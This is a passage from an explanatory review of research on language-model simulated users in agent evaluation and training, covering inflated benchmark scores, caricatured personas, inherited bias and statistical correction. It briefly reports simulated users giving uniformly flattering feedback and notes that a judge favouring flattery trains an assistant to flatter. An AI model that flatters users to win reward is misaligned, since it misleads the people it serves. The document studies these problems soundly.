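DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people. More capable models were not reliably better. The index rose with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four small models trained to imitate users or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

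The index weights its components equally, although different developers care about different ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks near the bottom because it writes nothing like a customer, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to those with people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent fails might do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated user than with DeepSeek-V3.1.

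### Why agents look better than they are

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customers volunteer information, stay polite and put up with mistakes.

An invented case shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the customer gives complete information and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. If 90 per cent of simulated customers but only 50 per cent of real ones give complete information, the success rates are

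simulated: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent

real: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent

The test overstates the agent's success by 14 points. It can also rank the worse agent first. Suppose a second agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time with complete information and 80 per cent without it, because it is better at asking for what is missing. This second agent would score 89 per cent with the simulated customers, which is lower than the first agent's score, but 85 per cent with real customers, which is higher.

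Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more difficult simulated user on 50 tasks by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent, and the simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Instructions to behave like a person can thus introduce new exaggerations. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

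Simulators also tend to be generous when they rate the agent. GPT-5.1 read people's conversations with the agent and filled in the same survey they had. Its ratings of how human-like the agent felt were on average 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale, a difference of more than half the scale's range. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

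The automatic database check also disagreed with the participants. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what customers care about. But customers can't see the database, so some may have been satisfied only because they didn't know the agent had changed the wrong thing.

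### Information that comes too early

The invented agents depend heavily on how much the customer tells them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) instead examined whether simulated customers follow their own instructions, including one to wait until the agent asks for information. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and had seven models play the customer. The tasks included 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the customer also has tools, as in a call to technical support. *MUA-RL* (2025), which uses simulated customers to train agents, also describes these tasks.

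The same agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent, depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions, most often by giving information too early. One customer began with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Another said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so, and the agent still passed.

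When customers gave information too early, the agent's success rate fell by about 4 points on average, though in some cases it rose. When the agent succeeded, it made about one fewer tool call if the customer had told it too much, so it got the same score for less work. Customers who pursued the wrong goal or gave up too soon were less common, but they lowered the success rate by 52 points.

Giving information early therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for inflated scores, at least with a strong agent that would have asked for it anyway. Information that real customers never provide, or get wrong, could matter more. The agent's success rate is also a poor way to choose a simulator. The agent passed 94.7 per cent of the telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini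 in 74 per cent.

Jain and Sandhu stress that they measured obedience, not realism. Some real customers volunteer everything at once, so a simulator that never did so would also be unrealistic. Their measure also has gaps, because the same language model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. A mechanical check of the telecom tasks found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had met every criterion.

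### One simulated customer for everyone

The people who played customers for Zhou, Sun and colleagues all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others.

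The first experiment used GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and varied the model that simulated the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9 per cent with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this difference of about 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

The comparison with people used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and each participant completed four. The American participants included white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. The calibration error below is again the average gap between the agent's success with simulated and with human customers at each difficulty level.

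| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The simulation matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants least closely. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant when Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, but only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

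The design can't separate dialect from other differences between these groups, such as how people approach the task. The researchers also removed cues about identity from the instructions and used the same simulated results for everyone, so the errors measure how badly one generic customer represents different people, not how well a model can imitate each group. Telling the simulator to write in African American Vernacular English might reduce the errors, but it could also produce an outsider's imitation of the dialect.

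### Underestimated on hard tasks, inflated overall

On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8 per cent of conversations with the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with the participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. The underestimate on the hardest tasks seems to contradict the finding that simulators make agents look better than they are.

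The two results are compatible, because one is about levels of difficulty and the other about the average. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time with simulated customers, with equal numbers of tasks at each rate. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent with the American participants. The simulation overstated the agent's success here too, though by less than many of the simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested.

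Part of the underestimate on hard tasks follows from how the researchers sorted them. An agent that failed every attempt at a task with simulated customers can only do the same or better with people, and one that always succeeded can only do the same or worse. Luck also plays a part, because each task had only five simulated attempts. An agent that can solve a task 30 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row. Some such tasks will be sorted into the lowest level and then look easier in any new test, even with the same simulated customer. Running the simulation again after sorting the tasks would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

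Agreeable simulated customers may also make some hard tasks harder, because a customer who doesn't object gives the agent no chance to correct itself. In one of the airline conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues reproduce, the agent was looking at the wrong booking. When it asked for confirmation, the person playing the customer answered "No" and then repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just questioned.

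The participants' success rates are not directly comparable between the two studies because the agents and tasks differed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used only conversations that passed an automatic check of whether the participant had followed the instructions. This probably removed some confused customers and raised the human success rate.

Confusion matters because it is a common reason for failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 49 per cent of cases and the customer alone in 40 per cent. With people, they blamed the agent in 24 per cent and the customer in 62 per cent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on how it handles misunderstandings.

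But the people in both studies were also playing a part. Someone paid to return Mei Davis's water bottle can misread the instruction, whereas a real customer would know what she had bought. A real customer might also be less patient, since it would be her own money. Human role-players are a better standard than a language model, but they can behave differently from real customers.

### When the right ranking is enough

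Inflated scores can still help a developer choose between two assistants, as long as the better one scores higher. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested in *SimulatorArena* whether simulated users rank assistants as people do. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each, a person worked with an assistant to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rated the assistant afterwards. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the simulated conversations.

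With a basic prompt, the simulated pupils wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for the real ones. To make the simulated pupils more realistic, Dou and colleagues used each person's conversation to extract a profile of traits such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. They compared the simulated and human ratings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated maths conversation cost 9 cents and a human one $5.33.

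A simulated pupil's behavior mattered more than its writing style. Adding only the person's writing style, including errors and punctuation, had little effect. For document writing, the simulator also needed information about the person's preferences for the text.

These correlations show that simulated users can be useful for comparing assistants, but probably overstate how well the simulators separate similar ones. Each of the 27 items in the ranking combined an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, so the agreement may come partly from every assistant doing worse on hard problems. In document writing, people rated the assistants about equally, except for two weak ones. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for the writing conversations, a range so narrow that their ranking means little.

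A simulator may also rank agents correctly for the wrong reasons, or rank them badly while appearing realistic. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) therefore proposed checking three levels separately. The first is whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. The second is whether simulated users resemble real ones as a population, for example in how often they report errors. The third is whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

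The researchers tested their method by planting ten faults in simulated users. Some users favoured a particular agent, some approved broken work, and some pursued a different goal. A good method should give these users lower scores. SimulatorArena's measures detected six of the faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. The new method detected all ten. However, the researchers had designed it with such faults in mind, and they counted a fault as detected if any one of its measures fell.

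Resemblance to people can mislead. When the researchers introduced a fault that cut conversations short, some population measures improved, because the simulated users had been talking for longer than real ones. But the shorter conversations gave the simulated users less opportunity to notice mistakes.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had used agents to build things such as websites and games. Unlike the τ-bench participants, these people were pursuing their own goals. The scores for five of the simulators, each out of 100, were:

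| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely than SimulatorArena's method did, but it was less accurate at ranking the nine agents. Based on the published rank correlations, SimulatorArena's method put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the right order, and Sonnet 5 put 26. This difference could be due to chance. The human ranking also isn't entirely independent of language models, because one inferred users' satisfaction from their messages.

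In one session, a user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files, and another only wrote instructions for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", and no scoring method can rank agents correctly from feedback like that.

Tests of whether simulated users sound human may not catch this. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave task success out of their test. They found that simulators rated as highly realistic could still differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and that the ratings depended on which model gave them.

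Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the developer has some evidence that the simulator's ranking is right. This is a sensible compromise for a shop, where an agent's mistake usually costs a refund.

### Patients and companions

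A chatbot's mistake can do more harm when the user is ill. Developers can test a health chatbot on simulated patients without putting real patients at risk, but a caricatured patient may be the easiest kind for the chatbot to recognise.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, gave six models descriptions of five real patients from published case reports. Playing each patient, the models described their eating habits and then filled in a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. The prompts did not include the patients' real scores. For the most severe case, with a real score of 5.25, the models' averages ranged from 4.91 to 5.68. For the mildest, with a real score of 2.64, they ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

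The models distinguished between patients on questions about behaviour, such as strict dieting. But on questions about dissatisfaction with one's body or preoccupation with weight, they chose answers near the maximum for every patient. When four of the models played a healthy person instead, they scored close to zero. Haase and colleagues call this a "missing middle", because the models can play someone who is healthy or severely ill, but not someone in between. The simulated patients' answers also varied little between repetitions, with 30 per cent identical in all 50.

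An invented test shows what this could hide. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 95 per cent of people with severe symptoms, who talk about little else, but to only 50 per cent of people with moderate symptoms, who mention a skipped meal while asking for a diet plan. If a fifth of its real users with eating disorders have severe symptoms, it responds safely to

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59 per cent

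of them. A test in which every simulated patient sounds severely ill would report 95 per cent. Haase and colleagues did not test a chatbot in this way, and five cases are too few to say how large the exaggeration usually is. But the models exaggerated most for the milder cases, where a chatbot could most easily miss the signs.

Chatbots that act as friends or partners are even harder to test, because the conversations are private and companies rarely share them. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 conversations, with the model playing both the user and the chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship with them. More than 4,000 people in four countries rated the conversations. To the researchers' surprise, these behaviours made the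 raters like and trust the chatbot less.

The simulation let Anthis and colleagues vary one behaviour at a time, which real conversations don't allow. But the readers were judging a chatbot's behaviour towards an invented stranger, and someone who has chosen a companion chatbot may welcome behaviour that an onlooker finds off-putting. The researchers also caution that the mix of simulated conversations may not match the mix of real ones. Each conversation was only four to eight turns long. Emotional dependence, one of the harms that worry researchers, may take months to develop, so a chatbot could pass all of these tests and still leave a lonely user dependent on it.

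## Simulated conversations as training data

Developers can also use simulated users to train an AI system. Caricatured users in a test distort a score, which the developer can check with real people, but in training they change the system itself, and the change remains when real people use it.

### How a caricature gets into a trained model

In reinforcement learning with a simulated user, an assistant gets a reward for each conversation and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The user's messages determine which situations the assistant practises, although it doesn't copy them. If simulated customers always volunteer their order numbers, the assistant gets no practice in asking for them.

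The reward often comes from another model that judges the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants were better when the simulated users supplied the rewards themselves. The simulated users' preferences then shape the assistant directly. A simulated user that is equally generous to every reply does little harm, because training depends mainly on which replies score higher than others. But one that gives flattering replies higher scores will train the assistant to flatter.

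Developers can also train an assistant to imitate finished dialogues. *PersonaFactory* (2026) provides about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages for such training, with the users' messages rewritten to suit invented personas from a bank of 743,010. A model trained on simulated dialogues learns both the wording of the replies and how they depend on the user. If simulated Asian users who ask for dinner ideas keep getting recipes with kimchi, the assistant learns to offer kimchi to Asian users.

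Personas may already contain stereotypes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when asked for personas with extreme psychoticism, a personality trait linked to hostility and impulsiveness, several models produced far too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary people. *PersonaFactory* used a model to screen each persona for stereotypes but still lists mass-produced stereotyped text as a risk. Screening personas one at a time also can't detect flattening.

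Selecting dialogues for quality can make a training set less realistic. In *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026), a language model rated the reference conversations 6.66 overall and dialogues from one synthetic method 8.56. A developer who kept only the highest-rated dialogues would favor the over-polished ones.

Personas can also supply judgments, such as which of two replies they prefer or whether a comment is offensive. Developers use these to train a classifier, or a reward model that predicts how much people would like a reply and is used to train another model. Suppose 60 per cent of nurses find a joke about hospitals harmless and 40 per cent don't. If every simulated nurse calls it harmless, the classifier is trained as if all nurses agreed. Losing this disagreement is probably the main danger here, because Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in simulated annotation but did find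 that the models' answers varied too little.

*FSPO* (2025) trains a model on the preferences of synthetic personas. For each question, the researchers pick at random which of two answers a persona prefers, then revise the persona's description to fit, so the model's stereotypes don't dictate every answer. With N questions, there are 2ᴺ possible combinations of preferences, or 1,024 for ten questions. But real people's preferences tend to be correlated, so random choices also produce combinations that hardly anyone holds.

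### What the objective leaves out

Suppose users come in several kinds, such as those who give complete information and those who leave something out. Let qₖ be the share of simulated users of kind k, and let Rₖ(θ) be the average reward that an assistant with parameters θ earns with them. Reinforcement learning searches for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = Σₖ qₖ · Rₖ(θ)

The developer would like to maximise the same sum with pₖ, the share among real users, in place of qₖ. Suppose again that 90 per cent of simulated users but only 50 per cent of real ones give complete information:

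| Assistant's habit | Reward, complete information | Reward, something missing | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Always asks first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Training favours answering at once, although real users would be better served by the assistant that asks.

The objective allows good behaviour, since an assistant that asked only when something was missing would do best with both populations. But the assistant has to learn this from a tenth of its conversations. GRPO, a common training method, has the assistant attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the simulated user supplies the missing fact anyway, attempts with and without a question score about the same, and the assistant learns nothing about asking. If qₖ is zero, it never practises with that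 kind of user.

Developers can therefore make simulated users more like real ones, or deliberately include more difficult users than they expect to meet.

### Models trained to speak as users

For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. The model, called UserLM, learned to use this summary and the conversation so far to predict the user's next message or to end the conversation.

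UserLM's opening messages were as varied in vocabulary as people's. On a measure of how rarely two messages share words, UserLM scored 94.6, real users 94.0 and GPT-4o 74.4. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant, and models that were better assistants tended to be worse at simulating users.

In coding and maths conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant, it solved 74.6 per cent of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. It may well be, but a lower score alone doesn't show that, because a simulated user who wrote gibberish would also lower it. UserLM's realism also depends on the setting. When it played customers on τ-bench, it gave out more identifying details than people did.

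Phan, Huynh and colleagues (October 2026) went further with *MIMESIS*, a simulator in sizes of 4 and 9 billion parameters, most of whose developers work at Meta. They built it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of text.
2. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. This taught it to write a private thought before each message.
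3. Finally, it practised 24 simulation tasks by reinforcement learning. In one of them, it had to show one of 13 difficult behaviours in a customer-service conversation, or none.

GPT-5.6 identified the 13 behaviours in the conversations from the second stage. The most common was judging a reply by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and blaming the assistant for not guessing something. A third of the practice conversations had no assigned behaviour, so that the simulator wouldn't always be difficult.

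On τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82 to 84 per cent of conversations with users simulated by leading companies' models, compared with 63.6 per cent for real people. With users simulated by the larger *MIMESIS* model, the average gap from the human success rate was only 6.9 points. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues also measured exactly 63.6 per cent for real people, with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, the other simulated users seem easier to help than real people partly because the agent was better.

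### Training an agent with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better agent. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by GRPO in five environments, with either GPT-5.5 or *MIMESIS* playing the user. They then tested the agents in those environments and three new ones, with nine other language models playing the user. The untrained agent scored about 18.5 on average, the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10, and the one trained with *MIMESIS* scored 29.54, so the gain from training was almost 50% larger with *MIMESIS* than with GPT-5.5. The agent trained with *MIMESIS* did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine simulated users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

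The average hides large differences between environments. These are the mean scores over the nine simulated users, calculated from the published results. The environments use different scales. The persuasion scores leave out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play that role.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
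| Solving riddles by asking questions | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Working out a hidden function | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Persuasion | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| Finding out what a vague user wants (new) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind (new) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Searching for information (new) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |

Practice with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse at handling vague users than it was before training, while practice with *MIMESIS* made it better, as we would expect from the objective. But the large improvement on hidden functions has no obvious connection with realistic users, and the gain in customer service was small.

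Phan and colleagues also trained the agent on feedback drawn from the simulated users' private thoughts. A model turned each thought and the user's next message into a short coaching note, and training then favoured words to which the agent gave a higher probability with the note than without it. This raised the average to 31.09. The thoughts are invented, however, so the agent is learning *MIMESIS*'s version of what a dissatisfied user thinks.

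All nine test users were language models. They may share habits that people lack, so an agent could improve with all of them without serving people any better.

### A trial with 283 people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user, and then tested them with people. One simulated user was an ordinary assistant model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages, much like UserLM.

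The 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The confidence intervals are 95 per cent:

| Comparison | Choices for the first assistant (%) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the realistic user, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
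| Trained with the realistic user, against role-play | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the role-playing model thus produced no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the assistant's score with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant's score also rose from 61.1 to 73.0 with a simulated user not used in its training. These scores came from different tasks than those in the human trial, but the contrast is a strong reason not to treat *MIMESIS*'s gains with unseen simulated users as gains for people. The simulated users did rank the assistants in the same order as people did, favouring the one trained with the realistic user.

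Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing model. They tested assistants on 1,024 real conversations, each with its own checklist of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1 per cent of the requirements. The score was 53.6 per cent after training with basic role-play, 56.6 with role-play that began with a real user's first message, 57.7 with personas such as an impatient user, and 61.5 with the realistic simulated user. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real first messages in only 51 per cent of comparisons, which could be chance. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant either, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

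The benchmark and the realistic user's training data come from the same collection of conversations, which may favour that user. The human trial doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing tasks and a small assistant, and it didn't include the version with personas. The real messages also represent only people who chatted with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so anyone who rarely used it then is still rare in the training data.

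### Does a consistent persona become a caricature?

Personas that fade during a conversation also cause problems in training. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after one kind reply, and a simulated student may accept any teaching style. An AI therapist or teacher trained with them would not learn how to help patients or students who are more difficult.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to prevent this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model decides whether each line r₁ to r_T of a simulated person fits the persona P. It gives 1 for a consistent line and 0 for an inconsistent one, and the score is the average:

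C = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Two further scores measure whether lines contradict each other and whether the conversation still implies the right answers to questions about the persona. The researchers used the first score as the training reward. It rose by 58.5 per cent for a simulated chat partner, 20.6 per cent for a student and 37.6 per cent for a patient, and stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

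This should reduce the drift towards a helpful assistant's opinions and manner, but the formula does not penalize exaggeration. A simulated beekeeper who mentions bees in every line can get a perfect score. A simulated depressed patient who laughs at a joke may lose a point, although depressed people do laugh. The score also depends on how the judge treats lines unrelated to the persona. Unless the judge counts them as consistent, the beekeeper loses points for talking about phones and has to show the persona in every line to score well.

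Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their view of identity is narrow and static and may penalise people who change their minds for good reason. Their scores don't measure caricature, so the effect on it remains unknown. The best indirect evidence is discouraging, because Xiao and colleagues found that the models that followed personas most faithfully also exaggerated the differences between personas most.

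The reward for *MIMESIS*'s difficult behaviours raises the same concern. It combines scores from 0 to 1 for showing the behaviour (e), showing it at a suitable moment (m), sounding natural (n) and staying consistent with the task (c):

reward = (2e + 1.5m + n + 0.5c) / 5

If a restrained performance scores 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, and an overplayed one scores 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.74 and 0.86, which favours overplaying. In practice, however, naturalness improved slightly during training, and the simulator remained cooperative when it had no difficult behaviour to show. The researchers also halved the reward when the simulator announced its behaviour instead of acting it out, which the 9-billion-parameter model did in 41 per cent of conversations at the start.

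In one published example, a simulated customer clearly exaggerates its persona. The customer is described as a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. In this role, the human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The larger *MIMESIS* model kept refusing, noted in its private thoughts that it was a private person, and finally asked for a transfer. An agent trained with many such customers might learn to give up on anyone who hesitates.

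### Do stereotypes carry over?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied invented life stories, ran the closest direct test. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 professional biographies. Between 0% and 50% of these were synthetic, written by the model itself, mostly in response to prompts designed to introduce gender bias. The trained model then guessed people's professions, recommended candidates for jobs and suggested salaries.

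When synthetic biographies were added to its training data, the model became better at guessing men's professions and worse at guessing women's. The salaries it suggested rose for both, but more for men. In job recommendations, the gaps between men and women were largest when the prompts had not asked for any gender bias, so filtering out openly biased prompts would not have solved the problem.

In a related experiment closer to persona prompting, researchers had a model answer opinion questions as people from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures, then trained it on a mix of its answers and real ones. The model became worse at tasks such as detecting misogyny, and higher shares of synthetic data made its stories about Arabic characters more negative. Small shares of synthetic data helped on tasks less directly related to bias.

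Stereotypes can reverse when a model is trained on synthetic text. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, it suggested higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. They suspect that its earlier training for fairness caused the reversal. They also tried warning the model about possible bias, masking words that named a group, and penalising differences between synthetic and real text, but none of these worked reliably across tasks. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, more synthetic text meant less human text, which may explain part of the harm.

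Repeated training can strengthen the effect. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model for five rounds on biographies it had partly written. A measure of the gap in accuracy between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4, even as the model became better at predicting its training text. With another way of generating the biographies, the measure rose to 18.8 but fell to 13.5 by the end.

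These studies used written texts and answers, and neither tested reinforcement learning or training on preferences. No one seems to have run the direct test for simulated conversations, which would mean training one assistant with caricatured personas and another with realistic ones, then comparing how well each serves real members of the groups the personas represent.

### Synthetic and human training sets

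Synthetic data can improve a classifier even if the data contain stereotypes, because the classifier may need more examples of rare material. *PersonaHate* (2026) used text generated with personas to train models that detect hate speech. It measured performance by F1, which falls when a model misses hate speech or flags harmless text. Llama 3.1 8B's F1, averaged over generated and human-written test sets, rose from 70.7 to 78.4 per cent. Four smaller models that other researchers had already trained to detect hateful or toxic text gained 0.5 to 4.3 points.

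The result shows that the synthetic text was a useful addition, but not that it can replace human text. Showing that it can would require giving a second copy of each model the same number of human-written posts and testing both copies only on text written by people. Such a comparison also seems to be missing for persona-generated data. Researchers would have to count errors separately for each group, because a classifier can improve on average while learning to recognize hatred only in the forms that a language model generates.

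Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that training a model on synthetic data from several models preserved more variety in the text it generated than training it on data from a single model. Human data most reduced a model's preference for its own writing, followed by synthetic data from several models. A developer who has to use simulated conversations can therefore at least draw them from several models, although those models may still share the same stereotypes.

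## Correcting simulated data with human data

Nobody has yet worked out how much human data would make up for the faults of simulated conversations used in training. Simulated surveys and experiments are easier to correct because they usually estimate a number, such as the share of people who support a policy, and researchers can use a sample of real people to measure how far off the simulated number is.

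Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated participants. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers agree with human ones in some past studies, then treat the two as interchangeable in a new study. In statistical calibration, researchers also collect human answers in the new study and use them to estimate and remove the simulation's error.

### Why a match on past studies is not enough

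A model may have matched a past study because it had read the results. Developers of the strongest models publish only the date when the training data end, so researchers can rule this out only for studies newer than that. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies, of which only the one by Hewitt and colleagues tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with people's.

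Even if a model has memorised nothing, its answers can mislead when its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, a model that caricatures two groups can exaggerate the gap between them while getting the total nearly right. High accuracy on individual answers doesn't prevent this. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, 95 per cent confidence intervals based on labels that were 90 per cent accurate contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

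Adding simulated answers makes the false confidence worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) calculate this effect for a case where 45 per cent of people hold an opinion and a model gives it with a probability of 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval contains the true value 81.4 per cent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 10.9 per cent of the time with 1,000.

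Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, found even worse results using the GPT-3.5 answers that Bisbee and colleagues had collected about how warmly Americans feel towards various groups. Intervals based only on the simulated answers contained the true average for 3 per cent of the ratings.

Their remedy uses the errors on older questions to set the width of the interval for a new one. It needs no new interviews, but it assumes that the new question can be treated as another draw from the same pool as the old ones. Even then, a guarantee of how often the intervals are right may hold only on average across questions. Hou and Wang give an example in which intervals are right 95 per cent of the time on average, but 99 per cent of the time for nine tenths of the questions and only 59 per cent of the time for the rest.

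### The correction step by step

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a new tram line. It has the age, income and other details of 50,000 residents, and uses a language model to simulate each resident's answer. The city also interviews 500 randomly chosen residents and simulates their answers with the same model.

Let Y be a person's real answer, with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and let f be the simulated answer for the same person. Whatever the simulation is like, it is always true that

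average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The city can estimate the average of f very precisely, because simulated answers are cheap. To estimate the average of Y − f, it needs people for whom it has both answers. Prediction-powered inference adds the two estimates together:

corrected estimate = mean of the 50,000 simulated answers + mean of (human − simulated) among the 500 people

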